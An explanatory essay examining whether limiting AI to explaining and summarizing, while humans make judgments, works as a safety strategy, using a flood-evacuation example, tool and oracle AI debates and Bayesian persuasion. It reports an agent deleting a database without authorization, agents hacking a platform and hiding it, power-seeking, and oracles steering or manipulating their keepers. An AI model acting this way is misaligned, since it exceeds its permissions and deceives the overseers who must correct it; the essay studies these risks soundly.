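# Limiting AI to explaining and summarizing while humans make the judgments: does it work as a safety strategy?

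## What the restriction allows and what it forbids

One proposal for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer is to limit what people may use it for. Under this proposal, called *the restriction*, people may use AI in *comprehension roles*, where it helps them understand something by finding, summarizing or explaining documents, or by tutoring. They may not use it in *judgment roles*, where it weighs up what matters, ranks the options, recommends one, decides, or acts.

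The restriction is a version of two older ideas in AI safety: tool AI, which computes results and shows them to a person but does not act on them itself, and oracle AI, which only answers questions. Both differ from an *agent*, an AI that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Ordinary chatbots routinely do more than explain. A chatbot will describe how two mortgages differ and then, if the borrower asks, recommend one. The restriction would allow the explanation but forbid the recommendation.

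### The four dangers

Supporters hope the restriction will reduce four distinct dangers. The most obvious is that AI makes mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors that made it into print. The Australian government published a Deloitte report containing a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, which came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. In biomedicine, invented references turned up in roughly one of every 277 papers in early 2026. Readers can hardly spot such errors from the document alone, because an invented reference looks just like a real one.

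The restriction allows quoting and citing, which are comprehension work, so it would not prevent mistakes of this kind. It does require a person to make a judgment before the mistake has consequences. In another of Li and colleagues' cases, nobody made that judgment before a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database without authorization.

It is uncertain how much protection the person gives, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the output leaves out. For example, an official might order an evacuation because the screen shows red, or never ask about the levee because the screen shows only rainfall. This can happen with any *decision aid*, a system that gives information or advice to a person who keeps the formal decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026)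 reviews earlier research and reports that decision software can produce automation bias and complacency even where a human keeps formal authority.

A different danger is an AI with aims of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers do not yet know how to set an agent's goals so as to avoid unwanted behavior, and that even a harmless goal can lead a capable agent to preserve itself and seek power, since both help with almost any goal. They propose instead a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain observations and assign probabilities to its explanations, with no goals to pursue in the world. Their proposal covers how the AI is built as well as how it is used. Restricting the AI's role alone would limit how it could pursue any aims it has, but would not change those aims.

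Automation also erodes human competence. Li and colleagues cite what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation, in which machines take over the routine cases that gave operators practice and leave the hardest exceptions to them. For example, an official who has followed the software through ten floods would have to manage the eleventh alone if the sensors failed.

The last danger is a decision that nobody answers for. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, and the airline then argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this. Moor (1979) had made the underlying point in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, writing that "one cannot sue a computer." He also described a way of dodging responsibility that the restriction would not prevent. A company spokesman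 announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when people made that decision and the computer only worked out which fifth of the employees had the least seniority.

### From retrieving to acting

Suppose a town lies below an old levee, heavy rain is on the way, and the mayor must decide whether to evacuate. An AI could help in nine ways, from the most modest to the most far-reaching.

| Output | What the mayor gets | Stage of automation |
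|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | River readings and the last levee inspection | Acquiring information |
| Summarize | Forty pages of reports cut to one | Analysing information |
| Explain | Why soaked ground makes the river rise faster | Analysing information |
| Weigh evidence | The signs for and against a flood, and how strong each is | Analysing information |
| Forecast | A 0.3 chance of flood | Analysing information |
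| Rank | Full evacuation, partial evacuation and waiting, in order of merit | Selecting a decision |
| Recommend | "Evacuate" | Selecting a decision |
| Decide | An evacuation order that stands without the mayor's approval | Selecting a decision |
| Act | Alerts sent, roads closed | Carrying it out |

Tutoring belongs with explaining: it is explanation fitted, over many exchanges, to what a learner gets wrong.

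The stages in the right-hand column come from human-factors engineering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. The restriction allows a high level of automation in the first two classes and little or no automation in the last two.

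Each class in the model runs on a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system may sit at a different level in each. Ranking, recommending and deciding are all ways of selecting a decision, each more automated than the last, so a rule against "automated decisions" doesn't settle whether a ranked list is acceptable. Parasuraman and colleagues chose levels of automation chiefly by their effect on human performance, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and how serious a bad outcome would be. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". By that standard, what the mayor does after reading an output matters more than how the output is labeled.

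Retrieving, summarizing and explaining are comprehension roles, while ranking and anything beyond it on the scale are judgment roles. Weighing evidence and forecasting lie in between. People who want something like the restriction disagree about how to classify those two, and even about the roles at either end.

A post by the project SAUFEX proposes one of the strictest versions of the restriction. It would let an AI scan legal documents for precedents or résumés for a list of keywords, but not rank candidates, settle a diagnosis or determine a sentence. The keyword scan is a shaky example, because an employer who reads only the résumés containing the keywords has let the scan reject the rest. *JudgmentLens* (2026) describes a working system with a similar limit. It explains court judgments and links each explanation to the source text, so that readers can return to the source, look at other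 evidence and reach their own conclusion. The study did not systematically show participants known AI errors, so it does not establish how often readers would use the links to catch one.

Bengio and colleagues draw the line later, after forecasting. Their Scientist AI would give probabilities, and people would decide how much risk to accept. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, goes further and lets the machine rank applicants and build a queue for human review. The machine may not reject anyone on its own, and a person sets the weights behind the ranking, can veto the result, and can ask the reason for it. Argamon (2026), in *Autonomous or Assistive Intelligence?*, draws the line later still, between recommending and deciding. The AI proposes, drafts and flags, while people approve and remain accountable for the decisions. The arrangements in *AllotNet* and Argamon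 fall outside the restriction, because ranking and recommending are judgment roles. They are less strict, but they are what many people have in mind when they say that a human should "make the final call".

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) varies the restriction with the risk instead of picking one point on the scale. AI may decide alone in low-risk routine work such as data entry and basic customer support. It may propose decisions, under mandatory supervision, in moderate-risk work such as content moderation, and it may only support people in high-risk work such as controlling surgical robots. This is sensible, but somebody has to sort the tasks beforehand, and the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds was doing basic customer support, which this scheme counts as low-risk. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* restricts the system itself rather than its outputs,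 by limiting how far one AI may combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

### Three things people mean by "judgment"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "judgment", which has three meanings here. When people praise a doctor's judgment about a shadow on a scan, they mean skill in *assessing uncertain facts*. A *value judgment* sets how good or bad each possible outcome is for the people it affects. A court's judgment is a *verdict*, which settles what will happen. The mayor's evacuation decision involves all three: whether the levee will hold, how bad it would be to empty the town for nothing, and whether to evacuate. The town could hand any one of these to a machine and keep the other two.

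Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who built the ELIZA chatbot in the 1960s and came to distrust what people read into it, made the best-known early argument for keeping judgment human. Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he separated deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing is the product of judgment, which includes emotion and other non-mathematical factors. Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes his practical conclusion that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Weizenbaum granted that a computer could make judicial decisions and might even reach correct ones, but he objected that it would reach them on bases no human being should accept, so better accuracy would not have changed his mind.

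Moor replied that "bases" is ambiguous. If it means the machine's internal workings, a difference from human workings proves little, since we trust other people's decisions without inspecting their brains. If it means the reasons the machine can offer, we have to examine them to learn whether they are good. Moor pointed to MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics and could explain how it reached its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found those recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

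Moor also separated decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to back, from decisions under fuzzy ones, such as which career to follow. A track record settles competence in the first kind, but for the second we have to examine the reasons. In the flood example, forecasts have a fairly clear standard, because a flood should follow a forecast of 0.3 about three times in ten over many such forecasts. No comparable standard exists for the claim that an unprepared flood is five times as bad as an evacuation. This seems to me a reason to place the cut after forecasting, whatever one's view of wisdom.

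 A forecaster can earn trust from a record, and somebody who sets payoffs cannot.

Moor would have let computers do a great deal, including drive cars with no human override if that saved lives. But he too thought computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. Li and colleagues, writing 47 years later, reach a similar position. They would automate checking and execution once validated, but leave people the authority to set and revise the goals and standards.

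The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define this reserved part formally in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. In the textbook model of a decision, a person picks an action *x*, the world turns out to be in some state *θ*, and the payoff is *u(x, θ)*. A prediction sharpens the probabilities of the states. Agrawal and colleagues assume that people must work out the payoffs, which the textbook model takes as known, and they use "judgment" only for that effort. In their radiology example, software reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to do a biopsy still depends on how bad it is to cut into a healthy patient and how bad it is to miss a cancer.

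Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans can set payoffs, because no AI of the time could infer people's utility functions. That assumption is now dated, since a language model will fill in a table of payoffs on request. The case for reserving payoffs to people therefore has to rest on whose lives and money are at stake, not on what machines are unable to do.

Bruce Schneier draws nearly the same line in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier on Security, 2025). He gives fact-based questions, such as whether a tumor is cancerous, to whichever of human or machine is more accurate, and leaves conflicts of value to people. Once people have worked out the rules, he adds, machines might apply them and send back the hard cases. Schneier would therefore have people decide how to weigh outcomes but let machines make many of the individual judgments.

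When humans keep the final judgment, limited attention can still leave some decisions to the machine. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a person who has formal authority over many decisions and judges each one better when monitoring fewer of them. The person does best by monitoring only the decisions where judgment is worth most. The machine has real authority, in the model's terms, over the rest, even where human attention would have improved the result. It only predicts and never recommends, but its predictions can settle the outcome without the person being lazy or biased.

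### The flood, worked through

Suppose evacuating the town means a loss of 1 whether or not the river rises, a flood that catches the town unprepared means a loss of 5, and staying put means no loss if no flood comes. If the chance of a flood is *p*, the expected loss from staying is 5*p*. Evacuating is better when 5*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is greater than 0.2.

Now the AI forecasts a chance of 0.3. The expected loss is 1.5 from staying and 1 from leaving, so the town should leave. If everyone accepts the payoffs and trusts the forecast, no judgment remains, and a rule that lets the AI say "the chance is 0.3" but not "evacuate" leaves people only a multiplication to do. Bengio and colleagues propose to use forecasts this way. One proposed use of their Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's action will do harm, and blocks the action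 if the estimate is above a tolerance that people have set. In a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio again proposes such systems as monitors that reject dangerous outputs. A machine built only to understand would then be giving verdicts, perhaps thousands of them, and people would make their judgment once, when they set the tolerance.

Suppose instead that the payoffs are in dispute. The hospital director objects that moving intensive-care patients will kill some of them, and puts the harm of evacuating at 2. The threshold rises to 2/5, or 0.4, so the same forecast of 0.3 now favours staying. The mayor can't learn which figure is right from a more accurate forecast, though a forecast near 0 or 1 would settle the decision under either figure. Some disputes don't affect the decision even at 0.3. Evacuation is then right for anyone who thinks the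 flood is more than three and a third times as bad as the evacuation, so a resident who says four times and a resident who says ten would both choose to evacuate.

Moor expected that reserving basic values and priorities for humans would limit computers very little, since people seldom change them. The hospital director's objection makes that doubtful. Everyone in the town has the same basic values as before, including saving lives and keeping their livelihoods, but they still have to work out what those values imply for this levee and these patients.

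Payoffs also affect summarizing, which is lower on the scale than forecasting. Suppose page 31 of the forty pages the AI is summarizing gives the number of patients on ventilators. Someone who thinks of evacuation as lost working days would leave that number out, but the hospital director would include it because it raises the threshold for evacuating from 0.2 to 0.4. If the summary omits it, the mayor will probably keep using 0.2 and order an evacuation, even though every sentence in the summary is true. Ji sees the same thing in the categories that institutions use, where need has already become a predicted cost and merit a score before anyone decides.

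Summarizing therefore requires judging what is relevant, and relevance depends partly on the payoffs. The mayor can make some of that judgment beforehand by telling the AI what to look for, but only as far as the mayor can guess what the forty pages contain.

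## The case for keeping AI to comprehension roles

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to make future AI "Friendly", with goals that would be good for humanity. He objected, among other things, that the institute planned only for agents, while practically all existing software was what he called a tool.

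His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the screen. The program does nothing to make the driver comply, and it has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by a single step. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a program in "tool mode" displays the action, the intermediate results it would probably lead to, and other actions that also score well. Programmers can usually choose either design. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

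Karnofsky denied that a tool AI was just an oracle AI under another name. He described two versions of an oracle. In one, the AI has dangerous goals, and its makers keep it in a "box" and hope to force useful answers out of it. In the other, they design its goals so carefully that it wants to answer helpfully. He took this second version from Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of his phone call with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and thought such a design was probably as hard as making a Friendly AI. He argued that a tool needs neither the box nor the careful design because it has no goals. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but nobody would have reason to suspect it of lying.

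Karnofsky hoped that a very capable tool could help researchers work out which goals would be safe to give an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, argued that a powerful planner would not be safe just because it displayed its plan instead of executing it. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outcompete tools.

Restricting AI to comprehension is stricter than Karnofsky's tool AI, which may recommend the best option but not act on it. Given the levee town's original payoffs and a 0.3 chance of a flood, a tool AI would rank "evacuate" above "stay" and show the expected loss of each. Under the restriction, the AI would report only the 0.3 chance, if the rules allow forecasts at all.

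The stricter rule has a drawback for the town. Because a tool displays its ranking along with the measure behind it, the hospital director could change the harm of evacuating from 1 to 2 and see "stay" rise to the top. This would quickly show that the disagreement is about the intensive-care ward, not the river. An AI that may not rank could explain how the threshold works, but the director would have to do the calculation.

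In another way the restriction is looser than Karnofsky's proposal. He relied on software built without goals, in which a programmer can see where the scoring ends and the executing begins. His idea that all intelligence divides this way was an intuition, and he said he was not highly confident of it. Even then, the workings of some programs were hard to display. One prize-winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and nobody could easily trace a prediction back through them. Today's language models have no separate scoring step to print out. A developer trains one large network, which can serve as a chatbot or, once the developer connects it to a browser and a command line, as an agent.

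Developers can still withhold those connections, which preserves part of tool mode, but a rule about how the model is used can't supply the rest. A model that is only allowed to explain is something like Karnofsky's tool if it has no aims of its own. If it picked up such aims in training, it is the boxed AI he was trying to get away from, and the two would look alike from the outside.

### Guaranteed control and checkable reasons

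Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, wants guarantees about the system itself. He proposes limits on AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and he calls much of what they would still permit Tool AI, including passive, general-purpose "oracles". He doesn't claim that tools are safe, since a chainsaw can hurt people, but a chainsaw isn't dangerous in the way a pet tiger is.

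His standard is "meaningful and guaranteed human control". Control is meaningful when people are closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions. It is guaranteed when the system's makers can give the probability of failure for anything it does on its own and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down.

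Limiting AI to explaining and summarizing provides something like the meaningful part of Aguirre's standard, but not the guaranteed part. Supporters might reply that no guarantee is needed, since an AI that only explains does nothing on its own. But summarizers also fail, and by Aguirre's standard a mayor who relies on one ought to know how often it leaves out something important.

Aguirre wrote that most AI systems of the time already left the key decisions to people, but that description quickly became outdated. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

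Aguirre's own organization, the Future of Life Institute, is more permissive about delegation. Its *Pro Human AI Declaration* says humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI and should be able to override the AI. A town council could sign the declaration and still let software order evacuations, as long as the council had chosen to do so and could call an evacuation off.

Another argument for limiting AI to comprehension roles came out of Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, which was based on the premise that people choose better when they understand more about an issue and when deep, wise thinking informs the advice they get. In *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, Oscar Delaney (2024) supported using AI to improve people's understanding but not to give them wise advice.

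Delaney uses "wisdom" to mean the ability to form good views by intuition. Intuitions are easy to state and hard to justify. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined a network that picked out strong-looking moves almost instantly with a search that played out their consequences. The network produced moves without explanations. Delaney worries about a period when AI has better intuitions than people on important new questions but has not earned enough trust for anyone to act on those intuitions blindly.

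He would rather have a "Peter Singer AI", which, like the philosopher, works out step by step what widely shared moral intuitions imply, than a "Dalai Lama AI" with many insights that nobody can trace. People would read the reasoning and form their own overall moral judgments. He means this for the early years of advanced AI, and accepts that people might one day hand over all the important decisions to a system that had proved trustworthy.

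David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and a judge of the competition, sided with Delaney in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. He doubted that anyone should want systems whose apparently deep insights people trust without transparent reasoning. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, thought a fuller essay would have asked what makes wisdom attractive and whether Delaney's concern has to be traded off against it. This is a real gap, because Delaney himself mentions firefighters who know by intuition how dangerous a building is, and a crew would want that warning from a machine even if it could give no reasons.

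The judges gave a larger prize to Chris Leong for essays on how to train AI that *is* wise. But Leong also wants AI to advise and people to act. He and Delaney agree that people should be in charge, but disagree about what kind of advice they should take from a machine.

Delaney's preferred AI would break the restriction. Given the premise that a town should evacuate when staying has the greater expected loss, a machine that works out the implications of premises will conclude that this town should evacuate. Aguirre's standard also allows an oracle to answer "Should we evacuate?", as long as the mayor decides. Karnofsky, Aguirre and Delaney all keep the action or the final judgment with people, but none of them forbids the AI to recommend what to do. Anyone who wants to forbid that has to argue for it from how the restriction is supposed to work.

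### Four mechanisms and what they assume

The simplest reason to limit AI to explaining and summarizing is that it can then affect the world only through what people do. Someone has a chance to catch an error before it does harm, and the effects can't come faster than people can read and act. Seven hundred AI agents can attack a website all night, whereas AIs that only explain would need people to carry out the attack.

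This assumes that the AI has no other way to affect anything. An AI that retrieves documents has to send requests to other computers, and that ability may let it do more than read. A town that took the restriction seriously would give the AI copies of the documents or read-only access.

The case for keeping AI to comprehension roles also assumes that the person between the AI and the decision-maker catches some of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI summarizes the condition of a town's levee, and the town engineer checks each summary before the mayor acts on it. If one summary in twenty is wrong and the engineer catches half of the errors, the mayor acts on a wrong summary one time in forty. But if the engineer knows the levee only through summaries from the same AI, the engineer will catch almost none of the errors. The rate then stays near one in twenty, and the check adds a delay. This calculation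 also assumes that the errors are accidental. An AI that was trying to steer the mayor would favor the errors that the engineer was least likely to catch.

Limiting AI to comprehension may also keep people in practice, because they go on making the decisions. The Future of Life Institute calls for humans to have both "authority and capacity" to override AI, and a mayor who is out of practice may keep the authority but lose the capacity. Aguirre makes a more optimistic version of this argument about science, writing that physics does not need an AI nuclear physicist because nuclear physicists already exist, and better tools would help them do more.

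This argument assumes that deciding is the part of the work that builds skill. But much of a professional's judgment comes from reading the source material, and the restriction lets people hand that reading to AI. An official who has worked from AI summaries through ten floods has practiced weighing evacuation against waiting, but has had no chance to learn what a bad inspection report looks like. People also need to make decisions often enough to get practice. A triage nurse makes dozens in a shift, but a mayor may face only one flood in a career, whether or not AI is restricted.

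Leaving the judgment to humans also makes it clear who is responsible for the outcome. If the mayor weighs the reports and decides that residents should stay, voters know whom to blame, which gives the mayor a reason to read the reports properly. This works only if the mayor had a real choice and the facts needed to make it. If the AI's summary left out the patients on ventilators, the mayor may take the blame for a mistake that began with a software company's product.

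An organization can be held accountable for what its AI does even when the AI isn't limited to comprehension roles. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot dealt with the passenger on its own, and the tribunal still held the airline accountable. The restriction does add an identifiable person who considered the particular decision, and a court or a voter may care about that for reasons beyond compensation.

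The remaining mechanism is that people can check the AI's reasons. The other mechanisms depend on this, because a person who can't check the output is a weak filter, learns little from using it, and can hardly be blamed for trusting it.

### Can people check the reasons?

Delaney sets a demanding standard for checking. He wants developers to train AI always to convey truthfully, in language people understand, what is going on inside it. Anyone reading the written argument would then be following the thinking that produced the answer. A commenter on Delaney's essay restated this as making language models superhuman at "faithful" chain-of-thought reasoning. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it is faithful if the model really reached the answer that way.

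Delaney also gives the main reason for doubt. He writes that when people give reasons for an intuition, they have often made them up afterwards. He guessed that a language model attached to AlphaGo would likewise struggle to offer anything better than after-the-fact justifications for the moves. The trend also weakens his case. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Such a model can still write out reasoning on request, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether that reasoning played any part in the answer.

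People can still check the claim itself. If the AI reports that inspectors found seepage at the north end of the levee, the mayor's staff can look in the inspection report, and they don't need to know how the AI arrived at the sentence. Invented references are the easiest errors to catch, because a search for the paper will find nothing. Those references reached print because nobody searched for them, and faithful reasoning from the AI would not have changed that.

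Aguirre would make such searches routine. He proposes AI systems that trace a claim from raw data through analysis to conclusion, using cryptography for some of the verification. AI assistants loyal to the reader would then check that record. Delaney also allows narrow AIs to do some of the checking. Using AI this way saves a lot of time, but it requires trusting the checker, and two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

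Looking up a summary's claims also doesn't reveal what the summary left out. To be certain of catching the missing ventilator numbers on page 31, the mayor's staff would have to read all forty pages, which would make the summary unnecessary. If they instead read four pages at random, they would have a one-in-ten chance of reading page 31. If the AI had left out something important from five different pages, they would have about a 43% chance of reading at least one of them. Spot checks will therefore expose a careless summarizer fairly soon, but they will probably miss a single omission, even an important one.

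Forecasts are even harder to check, since no document contains the true chance of a flood. People can judge a figure of 0.3 only by looking at its inputs and the forecaster's record. That record may include hundreds of river-level forecasts to compare with what happened, but it has none for the failure of this particular levee.

So checking works well for retrieval and for explaining settled facts, partly for summaries, and for forecasts only where there is a track record. This is a respectable argument for trusting AI more with the more modest tasks, and it holds even if nobody ever learns to read a model's reasoning.

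The need for checkable reasons supports a rule that AI must show its grounds, which is roughly what Delaney asks for, but it is a poor argument against recommendations. "Evacuate, because a 0.3 chance of losing 5 is worse than a certain loss of 1" is at least as easy to check as a forty-page summary. The town can quickly do the arithmetic, judge the 0.3 by the forecaster's record, and argue about the 5 and the 1. To justify a ban on recommendations, supporters of the restriction also need to claim that people who see "evacuate" stop checking, while those who see only the evidence carry on. That may well be true, but it needs to be tested in experiments.

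### Letting models act and keeping the power to stop them

Microsoft has taken a different approach. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. BNN Bloomberg reports that the code would require those models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways humans can understand, and to count any violation of the code as a failure. The last requirement addresses the worry that an AI will take dangerous steps to finish a task. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page draft is to guide the development of models from 2027.

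Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is compatible with models that act. The company also advertises a coding model it describes as "agentic" on the website where it presents the code. Microsoft shares the aim of limiting AI to comprehension roles, which is to keep people in control, but it pursues that aim through the model's obedience rather than a limit on its role.

The biggest practical difference is that under the restriction, nothing happens until a person acts, whereas an agent that obeys Microsoft's code continues its task until somebody stops it. The people in charge therefore have to notice trouble in time. An operator who doesn't know what 700 agents are doing can make little use of the power to shut them down. That makes the requirement for understandable communication at least as important as the shutdown requirement, and it brings back the difficulty of telling whether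 a model's account of itself is true.

The restriction and the code are also enforced differently. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that after six weeks of public feedback the company would use the code to train its models. Training may fail, and the failure may not show until someone tries to shut the AI down. A town can keep an AI from sounding the flood sirens by not connecting it to them, however the AI was trained. This is the restriction's greatest advantage, but it applies only to actions. The town can't block recommendations this way and still get explanations, because both are text. To stop an AI from writing "evacuate", the town would also have to rely on training, or on a filter that reads the output.

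Doing nothing is also not always the safe default. If the river rises at three in the morning while the mayor is asleep, an agent with access to the sirens could wake the town, but an AI that may only explain would have to wait for someone to read its explanation. The restriction works best when acting wrongly is worse than acting late, but under the town's original payoffs, acting late is worse in a flood.

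## The objection that an AI which only informs can still steer

Critics of the restriction worry that an AI which only informs can still *steer* people, meaning that it can change what they decide by choosing what to tell them and how, whether or not what it says is true. For example, an AI with no connection to a town's flood sirens can still write that the levee looks weak, and the mayor may then sound the sirens. If the AI can predict what people will do after reading each text it might write, then choosing a text amounts to choosing what they do. Critics therefore consider writing for people who will act on it a form of action.

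The worry goes back to early work on oracle AI, which is confined to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, found that even this kind of AI raises considerable difficulties. An oracle's keepers can disconnect it from the network, but it can still influence them through the answers they built it to give. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI*, the paper covers securing the hardware, deciding which questions are safe to ask, and the chance that the oracle will use social engineering to talk its keepers into something. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, interpret the 2012 paper as arguing that isolation guarantees little if the AI's goals conflict with its users'.

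### Choosing an explanation

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) pointed out that showing people a plan, as Karnofsky's tool AI would, is harder than it looks. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of move sequences. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers will therefore ask for answers that people can understand, and the AI will have to search through possible explanations, which Yudkowsky calls "explanation-actions", for one that scores well.

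It is hard to score an AI's answers without rewarding it for steering the person who asks. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the AI is scored on accuracy and cost. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the cure costs nothing. If the AI is scored instead on how good the outcome is, it might tell the patient something false that leads to a high-scoring outcome. If it is scored on the patient's happiness, it might talk the patient into taking drugs.

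Yudkowsky did not think any one of these failures was certain. He argued that an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English", and that anyone who turned it into a working program would face the same problems as the designer of an agent. He also admitted that he had made little progress on stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, which supporters of the restriction also need to explain.

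A designer can avoid some of this by having one part of the program work out the answer and another display it in a fixed format, without scoring the display by what the reader does next. This is a good solution for a route planner, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which produces the answer and its wording together. Developers also train these models partly on ratings of their responses, which makes the reader's reaction part of the score. Mattsson and colleagues note that such training favors responses that satisfy the user.

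Designers also can't list all the bad explanations beforehand. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a search program that had to design an oscillator without a component that engineers thought essential. The program turned the circuit board into a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. A powerful search through explanations could likewise find bad ones that nobody had thought to forbid.

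Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* goes further, arguing that when people ask a tool AI how best to reach almost any goal with the resources they have, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues the goal. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most capable. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might only arrange for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

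A commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu to someone who asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is true of Google Maps, but telling an AI to suggest a plan and then stop limits only what the AI does, not what the plan contains. Armstrong's argument is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's tool than to the restriction, because nobody asks an explain-only AI for a plan. However, people can come to rely on an explainer for everything they know about a levee, and such an explainer has much of the influence Armstrong describes.

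### Forecasts that make themselves true

The answer in Yudkowsky's example is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because somebody heard it. A milder case can arise without a superhuman AI. Before a storm, a town publishes an AI's forecast of whether the shops will run out of bottled water. If the AI forecasts a shortage, people hurry to the shops, which run out 95% of the time. If it forecasts no shortage, most people stay at home, and the shops still have water 80% of the time. An AI scored on accuracy therefore does better by forecasting a shortage, which the forecast then causes, even though the AI has not lied and has no goal involving water.

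*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that this risk arises when an oracle has a lot of freedom in wording its answer, since it may find a wording that makes the answer come true. A warning should instead help prevent what it predicts. If the AI forecasts that forty people will drown and the town evacuates, nobody drowns and the forecast turns out wrong. This is the best possible result for the town, but a developer who scores the AI on accuracy would penalize the AI for it.

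The problem arises when people's reactions change the outcome and developers score the AI on outcomes that came after people had read its answers. A forecast of a river's height doesn't meet the first condition, because the height depends on the rain, whatever the AI writes. A model that learns only from old records doesn't meet the second. Nobody in those records had read its forecasts, so it gets no reward for influencing readers.

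### A prosecutor who never lies

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far a sender can steer a reader who is perfectly rational, knows what the sender wants, and never hears anything false. Their example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no reason to prefer either verdict, and the model assumes that she convicts.)

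The prosecutor designs the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

Take 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If the investigation always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Since 3/7 of 70 is 30, the judge receives 60 reports of "guilty", half of them about guilty people. By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after such a report is

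0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

and she convicts all 60. If he flagged any more of the innocent, the probability would drop below 0.5 and she would acquit everyone.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Judge's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30 |
| Finds the whole truth | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 30 |

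The judge makes the same number of mistakes as she would have made with no evidence, but now 30 innocent people go to prison instead of 30 guilty people going free. Being more suspicious wouldn't help her, because she already knows everything about the prosecutor's motives. Her rationality limits the prosecutor only by requiring that her beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it. They do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

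A track record wouldn't expose him either, because his reports are perfectly calibrated. When they imply a 0.5 chance of guilt, half of the defendants are guilty, and when they imply no chance, none are. A good record is evidence that a forecaster's numbers are honest, but it doesn't show how much more the forecaster could have told.

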